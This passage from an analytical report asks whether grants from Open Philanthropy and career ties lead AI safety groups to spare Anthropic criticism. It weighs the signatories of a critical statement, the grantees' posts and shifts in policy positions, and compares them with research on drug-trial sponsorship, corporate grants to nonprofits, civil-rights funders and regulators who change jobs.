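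More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The website names 92 of them with their affiliations:

- Forty-three are academics who list no post at an AI safety or campaign group. They include the economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.
- Seventeen founded or work for such groups. Three are from the Future of Life Institute and two from PauseAI, which the institute funds.
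- The other 32 are mostly technology founders, authors, lawyers and activists.

The academics' signatures are weak evidence about the effect of funding, since few of them depend on grants for AI governance. The 17 are more informative, because Hendrycks, Soares and Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all work for groups that have had large grants from Open Philanthropy. Stephen Casper, one of the 43 academics, has also been a grantee. So Open Philanthropy money does not permanently stop people from attacking Anthropic by name, but only an attack by someone who expects to need more of that money could show that it doesn't stop people while they are being funded.

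Elmore signed the statement with PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, and its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, even though PauseAI had withdrawn its endorsement of her leadership weeks earlier. The statement mostly follows PauseAI's rule against attacking people's character, but "self-serving" comes close to breaking it.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism two months before, when Coxon resigned. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. This doesn't answer the signatories' accusation well, because they complain that Anthropic had weakened that policy. Safeguards that are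 strong by industry standards could also be inadequate for self-improving AI.

### Why a name may be missing

None of the 92 people lists an affiliation with RAND, METR, Redwood Research or Coefficient Giving, or with the three Open Philanthropy grantees marked "nobody named" in the table. Yudkowsky's name is missing too, although he openly criticizes AI companies, so a pause campaigner could not safely infer from these absences that the groups are afraid to criticize the companies.

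The AI Now Institute is a similar case. Its *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as saying that Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety". She thinks the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its products can do now. Someone with that view might strongly dislike Anthropic and still refuse to sign a statement that opens with AI escaping human control.

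Some people may have signed without appearing among the 92, because the site shows fewer than a tenth of the signatures. The organizers may not have asked others to sign. Employees of a university institute or a government contractor may need permission to sign anything political. An evaluator may think it should not denounce a company whose models it tests, just as an auditor would not campaign against a client.

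Others disagree with the statement itself. Eight days before it appeared, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a debate among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. Anyone who prefers the second approach and thinks Anthropic is the most responsible developer has a reason not to sign. Moskovitz's call for every leading company to slow down is also compatible with thinking that a statement against one of them is a mistake.

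Another possible cause is fear of losing money or friends, which Hendrycks says kept many groups from signing. The published names can't confirm his claim, because they would look the same if most of the missing people had simply disagreed.

### The list of critical grantees

Grantees criticize companies far more often in ordinary posts than in formal statements. When readers doubted Muehlhauser's claim that Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticized companies, he posted examples under the username lukeprog. A colleague had gathered them, and Muehlhauser called them a "convenience sample", meaning that they were chosen because they were easy to find.

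Of the list's 32 links, 29 lead to posts on X from 18 accounts, including six posts by Adam Gleave of FAR AI. The other three lead to an essay by Casper, a Future of Life Institute report card on AI companies that several grantees helped to grade, and an open letter that several grantees signed demanding protection for AI whistleblowers.

Muehlhauser withdrew the two Future Perfect journalists and offered a post by another grantee, Matt Reardon, in their place. Habryka also questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, because the center had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time over conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would consider doing so again. Neyman stayed on the list, although the center was trying to stay independent of Open Philanthropy when he was most relevant as an example. Excluding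 the two journalists and Reardon, 27 posts from 16 accounts remain.

The posts' dates, which are encoded in the number in each X link, suggest that they were mostly about OpenAI. Thirteen of the 27 date from 17 May to 6 June 2024, when OpenAI was losing safety researchers and journalists had revealed that it made departing staff promise never to criticize it. Another eight date from 25 September to 1 October, when OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company became public. Some of those eight may concern SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed that same week.

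The only link clearly about Anthropic alone is Casper's essay on the company's interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. The list also includes a post by Casper from 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published the research. The institute's report card covered six companies and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C. On this evidence, grantees criticized OpenAI several times as often as Anthropic.

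OpenAI's conduct might account for the whole gap. A fairer comparison would use something both companies did, and the secret non-disparagement agreements are close to that. OpenAI's came to light in mid-May 2024 and Anthropic's at the start of July. The sample has 13 posts from the three weeks after the first disclosure and none from July.

That looks like favouritism, and it is the most suggestive detail in the list, but the two cases differed. OpenAI had threatened former employees' shares, often worth millions of dollars, while Anthropic said soon after people began asking about its agreements that it would stop enforcing them. The argument over Anthropic's agreements also took place largely on LessWrong, but the colleague searched mainly on X. A proper study would collect everything the same 16 people wrote about both episodes, on every site, and compare it with what equally prominent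 people without grants wrote.

### Two past grantees before and after

If a group takes harsher public positions after a grant ends, the grant may have been restraining it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute at first appears to fit this pattern. Open Philanthropy made its last large grant to the institute, $7.7 million over two years, in 2020. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful models, and in early 2024 the institute reorganized around that goal.

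The money did stop before the demand for a halt. The institute had also received very large cryptocurrency donations in 2021, so by 2023 it could risk offending a former funder. But Yudkowsky had warned since before Open Philanthropy existed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and he kept saying so throughout the years of the grants. He later asked for a different remedy, but his opinion of the danger had not softened while the institute was funded.

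The events of 2023 are a simpler explanation for that change. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter the same month, and Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May. Neither the institute nor Meindertsma had just come off an Open Philanthropy grant. People with different funders all demanded a halt within about ten weeks, so the funding of any one of them probably isn't the reason.

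Soares, the institute's president, has since directed the argument at Anthropic specifically. The day after the MisAnthropic Statement appeared, he published his own essay, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether a company can justify making something so dangerous on the grounds that its rivals would be less careful, but he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei began talking about whether Coxon had meant Anthropic. These objections concern what Anthropic has done and said, and he could not have made most of them in 2020, before the company existed.

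The Center for AI Safety's public positions also became harder on Anthropic over time. In May 2023, while Open Philanthropy was one of its major funders, the center published a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. In 2024 the center co-sponsored a bill that Anthropic wanted to weaken, and in 2026 it led a statement that attacked Anthropic by name.

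Knowing when the center received its last Open Philanthropy grant would help to interpret this sequence. If the money ended before the work on SB 1047 began, the center may have felt free to be tougher. If grants continued into 2025 or 2026, they evidently didn't prevent the change. But in the same period Hendrycks began advising xAI, and Anthropic grew from a small laboratory into one of the leading developers, then weakened its pledge to pause. Even a critic with no funder would therefore have had more to object to in 2026 than in 2023.

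### Counting the cases

The ten groups in the table and four cases from outside it make 14 in all. The count below shows how many fit the claim that money or ties led a group to spare Anthropic criticism.

| Result | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fits, with other plausible explanations | 2 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute; the list of critical grantees |
| Contradicts | 4 | Center for AI Safety on SB 1047; Center for Human-Compatible AI; RAND; METR |
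| Uninformative | 8 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Centre for the Governance of AI; Horizon; Future of Life Institute; PauseAI groups; Encode; AI Now; Public First Action |

RAND is included because its staff used Open Philanthropy's money to promote licences for AI developers in 2023, while Clark publicly opposed licensing. METR has less money at stake, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to test Anthropic's models. It still questioned the methodology of the company's risk report, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

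The four contradictions refute a strong version of the accusation, in which the funder's money or Anthropic's favour reliably keeps groups quiet, but not a weaker one. RAND might have been even harsher without the money, and famous or well-established institutions may be able to take risks that a six-person think tank can't. The uninformative group is the largest, and it contains three of the organizations that campaigners complain about most. Those three take no positions on bills, so comparing public positions can't show whether the accusation is true of them.

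A fairer test for such groups would be to score their research blind, as with the people who changed jobs, for how much its recommendations would constrain Anthropic, and to compare it with work by unfunded academics on the same topics. Even then, a difference would not show that funding had softened the groups' positions, because Open Philanthropy could have chosen groups that were already milder.

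### Watching what groups do when Anthropic changes its mind

Changes in Anthropic's position can help distinguish funder influence from funder selection. A funder can choose groups that already share its views, but it can't have chosen a group in 2024 because that group agreed with a position Anthropic took in 2026. If financially dependent groups change their positions when Anthropic does, and independent groups don't, selection alone can't easily explain the difference.

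Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, may provide such a case. In 2025 Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill, which the company had shared with a few congressional offices, that would have overridden much state law on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, denied that its principle had changed. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong national standard. He said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and preserved their courts' rules on liability. Anthropic also planned to revise it so that states could regulate outside evaluators and a company's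 ability to shut down a model.

Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard. The draft would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court, with an independent evaluator's backing, before it could block a dangerous model. Cimino compared this to emergency powers over workplace hazards and chemicals. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was badly wrong, because a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also thought Anthropic appeared to be putting its business interests first. He did not consider the draft clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so many state laws.

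Groups can now support an alternative to a broad federal override of state AI rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor, which would let states go further than the national law. It also reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, which are the kinds of rules a broad override could block.

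Suppose ten groups depend on donors with Anthropic shares and ten do not, and eight of each opposed pre-emption in 2025. After Anthropic's draft, suppose five of the dependent groups and seven of the others still oppose pre-emption. One independent group has dropped its opposition, perhaps because Congress now looks readier to pass a serious law. Three dependent groups have dropped theirs, and the money might explain the difference of two.

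Even then, the two might have moved because they trust Anthropic's judgement, and a funder can choose grantees who already do. One could compare them with people who trust the company but take no money from its shareholders, such as sympathetic professors. Trust would be the likelier cause if those people also came to support the draft, and funder influence if only the grantees did.

Encode's position has been on record since 2025, and Amodei publicly answered one of its lawyers, Nathan Calvin, during the argument over the draft. The three think tanks that have not taken a side may never do so. Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so anyone who wants to know what groups thought before that money arrived would have to record their positions this winter.

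## Studies of funders and job moves in other fields

AI governance groups are too few and too young for anyone to measure statistically how grants affect what they say. Medicine, business regulation and finance have decades of records covering thousands of grants and job moves. The most useful studies follow the same organization or person before and after a grant or job change, because long-standing views can't explain a shift that comes just after a grant.

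### Drug companies and clinical trials

The largest body of research concerns drug companies. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Their 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, covers more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

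Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion about a drug, about 80 of 100 sponsored ones would. The 95 percent confidence interval for conclusions is 1.19 to 1.51, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the reviewers graded this part of the evidence as low quality.

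Careless methods don't explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference on most standard safeguards, and sponsored trials did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often, which suggests that some authors described their findings more favorably than the data supported.

The review's main weakness is that it compares different studies of different products. A company may pay for trials of drugs it already expects to succeed, or it may test its drug against a weak alternative. Either could produce the gap without any researcher changing a conclusion for money.

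Newer figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those that also had other funders. The other funders may have restrained the company, or they may have preferred to join trials with less certain outcomes.

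A review of 67 trials of additives to infant formula, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80 percent) and 7 of 11 independently funded trials (64 percent). The ratio, 1.26, is close to the figure in the much larger review, but 11 independently funded trials are too few to tell a gap of this size from chance.

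These findings carry over poorly to Good Ventures. A drug maker sells the product being tested, often designs the trial and may control the data. Good Ventures sells no AI models and at most owns a small stake in a company that does. Most of the think tanks' work also differs from a commissioned trial, because a group with a grant for general support chooses its own questions and can publish without showing the donor its results.

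The closest match in AI to a sponsored drug trial would be a company paying an outside evaluator to test its model, and METR refuses such payments. Sponsored drug trials tended to favour the sponsor even when their methods passed the usual checks, so careful reasoning in a think tank's policy report doesn't prove that the funder had no effect on it.

### Corporate grants and comments on regulations

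When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite and consider public comments. Companies comment, and so do charities, think tanks and campaign groups. Officials may treat these nonprofits as a check on the companies, but some of the nonprofits have received money from the same companies.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched grants from the foundations of large American companies to comments filed on government rules between 2003 and 2016. Their sample had 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits. For each pair of company and nonprofit in each year, they checked whether both had commented on the same rule, and whether the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before.

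Such joint commenting is rare, happening in 0.175 percent of cases. The table shows how much higher the chance was after a recent grant, depending on what the economists held constant.

| Held constant | Increase after a recent grant (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.167 |
| Year, and how active each company and each nonprofit usually is | 0.727 |
| Year, and the usual behaviour of each company–nonprofit pair | 0.133 |
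| The pair's usual behaviour, and how active each side was that year | 0.080 |

The top row mostly compares pairs that have a funding relationship with pairs that don't. The 0.133 comes from comparing each pair with itself, to see whether the nonprofit joined the company in commenting more often just after a grant than at other times. Almost 90 percent of the original gap disappears in this comparison, so most of it evidently reflected lasting affinities, such as that between a drug company and a health charity, which would exist without any particular grant.

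The remaining increase is still large for such a rare event, at 76 percent. The timing also suggests that the money played a role, because in the strictest comparison, grants made in the year after the comments had no link to joint commenting.

Following the same pair over time can miss steady influence. If a company gives every year and the nonprofit defers to it every year, the method counts the deference as part of the pair's usual behaviour. This could be true of a think tank that has relied on Open Philanthropy since its founding. The 0.133 may therefore leave out some influence, although the 1.167 still includes a great deal of selection.

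The evidence that grants change what nonprofits say is much weaker. The economists measured how similar two comments were by comparing their words, giving more weight to unusual ones. After a grant, a nonprofit's comment was closer to its donor's by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation, a small shift that barely met the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance. They also scored how negative each comment was and found no detectable change in how closely the nonprofit and donor matched. They ran that test to rule out that grantees were using the donor's vocabulary to argue against it, but it also provides no evidence that nonprofits moved towards the donor's attitude.

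Bertrand and colleagues discuss two explanations. Under "comments-for-sale", nonprofits change what they say in return for money. Under "facilitation", the company funds a nonprofit that already agrees with it on the rule in question, and the grant helps the nonprofit afford to speak. The economists note that facilitation would require companies to target their grants very precisely, but they can't rule it out.

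In both cases, an official who doesn't know about the grant may mistake the nonprofit's agreement for independent support. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation.

Individual cases show that funders sometimes apply outright pressure. The coal company Peabody had often given money to the St. Louis branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), an American civil rights organization. Peabody stopped giving after the branch criticized coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch's president asked why, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends." In Florida, another part of the NAACP received $225,000 from a power company and filed comments that copied the company's lobbying material word for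 word.

The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, without conditions, to an association of children's dentists that had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. The association then began calling the evidence "unclear". The grant may not have caused the change, but a grant for general support doesn't guarantee independence.

Companies sometimes record why they give grants. A leaked 1994 document from the Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, has a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its grants. According to one entry, Mobil, which had an employee on the board of the National Safety Council, had gotten the council to oppose requirements for alternative fuels. No comparable document from Open Philanthropy has surfaced.

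These cases are probably not typical of corporate giving. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 35 percent of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

The study of comments is a better guide to AI governance than the drug trials, because the recipients are nonprofits with their own missions and many of the grants didn't pay for a particular piece of work. But a nonprofit can read its corporate donor's comment and see exactly what the donor wants. Good Ventures is a couple's foundation with many interests, and Moskovitz has publicly asked Anthropic to slow down, so a grantee that wanted to please him would have trouble deciding what to write. Anthropic's own gift to Public First Action is more like the corporate grants in the study.

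Think tanks may be harder to sway than other nonprofits. A grant was less likely to lead a nonprofit to start commenting if it did research or policy work, though this result was marginally significant at best.

The pause campaigners mostly complain about silence, which leaves no text to compare. The economists considered whether companies were paying experts to keep quiet but thought their results suggested otherwise, since grants tended to bring more comments from groups with relevant expertise. But a company fighting a rule wants allies to speak up, while a funder that wanted to protect Anthropic might be satisfied with silence.

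### Foundations and the civil rights movement

Foundations have no product to defend, so their record with social movements is in some ways closer to the AI case. Scholars disagree about what foundation money did to the American civil rights movement. Some think funders drew militant groups into safer work, so that those groups became milder after they got grants. Others think funders mainly helped groups that were already moderate to hire lawyers, researchers and managers, so that the moderate groups grew faster without any group needing to change.

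In a 1986 article, *Channeling Black Insurgency*, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert traced foundation grants to the Black civil rights movement and the movement's development from the 1950s to 1980. They found that the grants were largely a reaction to protest. Black communities had organized the movement themselves, and foundations gave generously only after it had grown. The money then went mainly to moderate, professionally staffed organizations, which Jenkins and Eckert concluded had channelled the movement towards professional work. But a history of one movement can't show what the same groups would have done without the grants, and by the late 1960s the movement was changing for many other reasons.

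The Ford Foundation's choices fit that pattern and are a clear case of funder selection. In the late 1960s its largest civil rights grants went to the NAACP and the National Urban League, and one of its programme officers described a preference for "rational" and "constructive" programmes over "the man in the street", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Critics cite the Congress of Racial Equality as an example of taming. The writer Robert Allen argued in 1969 that Ford's money had moved the group from black power towards black capitalism.

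NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2014) credits a handful of foundations with modest but useful support for the movement's main organizations between 1955 and 1965. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside money for moderate groups rose as radical groups became more prominent. If AI donors behave the same way, PauseAI's protests may be increasing donations to the think tanks that its supporters criticize.

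The strongest claim that a funder changed a group's direction comes from Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). She argues that a small foundation, the American Fund for Public Service (better known as the Garland Fund), moved the NAACP from fighting lynching to fighting school segregation, and calls the process "movement capture". Left-wing activists ran the fund with about $1 million that a young heir, Charles Garland, hadn't wanted.

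Francis has evidence from before and after the grant. She read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940, eleven meetings a year, and counted how often they dealt with racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence was the most frequent topic every year until 1931. Education then rose sharply and took up most of the agenda.

She also used letters to reconstruct how the grant came about:

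- In 1922 and 1923 the fund gave the NAACP about $3,400 for its campaign for a federal law against lynching. At that time it only answered applications and had a policy of not steering its grantees.
- In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only black member of the fund's board, advised the fund to put lynching first. Schools came last on his list of five.
- In May 1929 the board stopped taking applications and decided to design its own projects.
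- That October a committee proposed a programme of about $300,000 for black civil rights, with only $10,000 for work on lynching.
- In March 1930 the fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper plan. White sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and added, "I have no pride of authorship".
- The fund approved $100,000 by six votes to five, for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing. Lynching was no longer part of the programme.

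The NAACP could hardly refuse. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported it and no donor had given it as much as $1,000.

The historian John Fabian Witt disagrees with Francis about who used whom. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) summarizes their published exchange, in which Witt contends that the NAACP's leaders quietly turned the fund's money to an agenda they already had. Johnson's seat on the board gave them a way to do so, although he had to bargain with the two white members of his committee.

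The later history supports each side in part. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) reports that the Depression shrank the fund and the NAACP ended up with barely $30,000. Its lawyers nevertheless kept up the campaign until 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. An organization that was campaigning only for the money would probably have stopped much sooner. But a grant can also start work that continues without it, because by then the NAACP had lawyers, cases and a reputation in that field.

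The final narrowing to schools was also partly the NAACP's own decision. The fund had left its lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, a choice between schools and transport. In 1934 he had $10,000 for the two, thought it too little for both, and chose schools. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025), a blog post about Witt's book on the fund, presents Houston as sincerely believing that education and lawsuits were the way to lasting change.

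The count of board minutes also has a weakness, since a board with a new grant for school cases will spend more time discussing them whether or not its members have changed their priorities. The letters are better evidence because they show White and Johnson resisting parts of the plan while it was being written. But they concern a single organization, and there is no similar group without a grant to compare it with.

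The Garland Fund's history is relevant to the AI case because the fund pushed a grantee towards its own priorities despite having no financial interest in the outcome. Its directors were unpaid radicals who sincerely wanted to help. Coefficient's calls for founders to work on topics it has chosen resemble the fund's 1929 decision to design its own projects, although Coefficient also considers other work.

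The NAACP's story gives much weaker support to the claim that funders make groups milder. Suing to end segregation across the South was not a timid programme, though one Communist on the fund's side called Houston an "Uncle Tom" for relying on courts and schools. The subject of the work changed, and an AI governance group could likewise move from one demanding goal to another without becoming milder.

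The taming account also fits AI governance less well because it applies to militant movements that existed before the funders came. Many AI think tanks started with professional staff and money from Open Philanthropy, so they had no earlier militant period.

### Analysts and lawyers who change jobs

Credit analysts rate how likely a company is to repay its debts, and some later go to work for a company they have rated. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied such moves in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016). Because two agencies often rate the same company, the researchers could compare the departing analyst's rating with another agency's rating at the same time. An improvement in the company's finances should have raised both ratings.

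The study found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before they left. They did not inflate their ratings of the other companies they covered, so it is unlikely that they were generous with everyone. This is unusually good evidence of favouritism, because the study follows the same people over time and checks their ratings against a second opinion. Its main limit is that it covers only analysts who got such jobs, so it can't show how many others inflated a rating in the hope of one. It also can't rule out that some analysts rated a company highly because they had come to admire it before joining it.

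Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, face a similar temptation, because many leave for private law firms that defend companies against the SEC. They could go easy on those firms' clients to please a future employer, or fight hard to show their skill. Ed deHaan and three colleagues tested both ideas in 2015, using the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged how tough each case was by the damages the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed and whether the SEC pursued the chief executive.

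On the whole, the lawyers who later left for such firms had been tougher, though the researchers found some signs of favour-seeking in parts of the sample. The comparison is weaker than the one for credit analysts, because ambitious lawyers may be both more aggressive in court and more attractive to employers. It also covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss any favour a lawyer did for a future employer by persuading colleagues not to sue.

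The two findings are compatible because the employers wanted different things. A company gains directly from a better credit rating. A law firm gains from hiring someone who knows how to win, and a lawyer who loses on purpose looks incompetent. Anthropic resembles both, because it benefits if a think tank researcher scrutinizing it goes easy on it, but it also hires people for their skill at finding problems with AI systems. A researcher who wants to work there on safety testing might do best by publishing a sharp criticism of its tests, but someone who hopes to join its policy staff has less reason to denounce its lobbying.

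Employers also pay for contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access. The study doesn't measure whether anyone softened a judgement, but it suggests that a former grantmaker or congressional fellow may be worth more to an AI company while their old colleagues are still willing to talk to them, which gives them a reason not to offend those colleagues.

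Researchers could repeat the credit-rating study on a small scale in AI, because SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both grade the same companies on safety. If someone who worked on SaferAI's ratings later joined Anthropic, researchers could check whether SaferAI's score for the company rose before the move while the institute's grade did not. A single move would prove little, and most think tanks don't grade companies.
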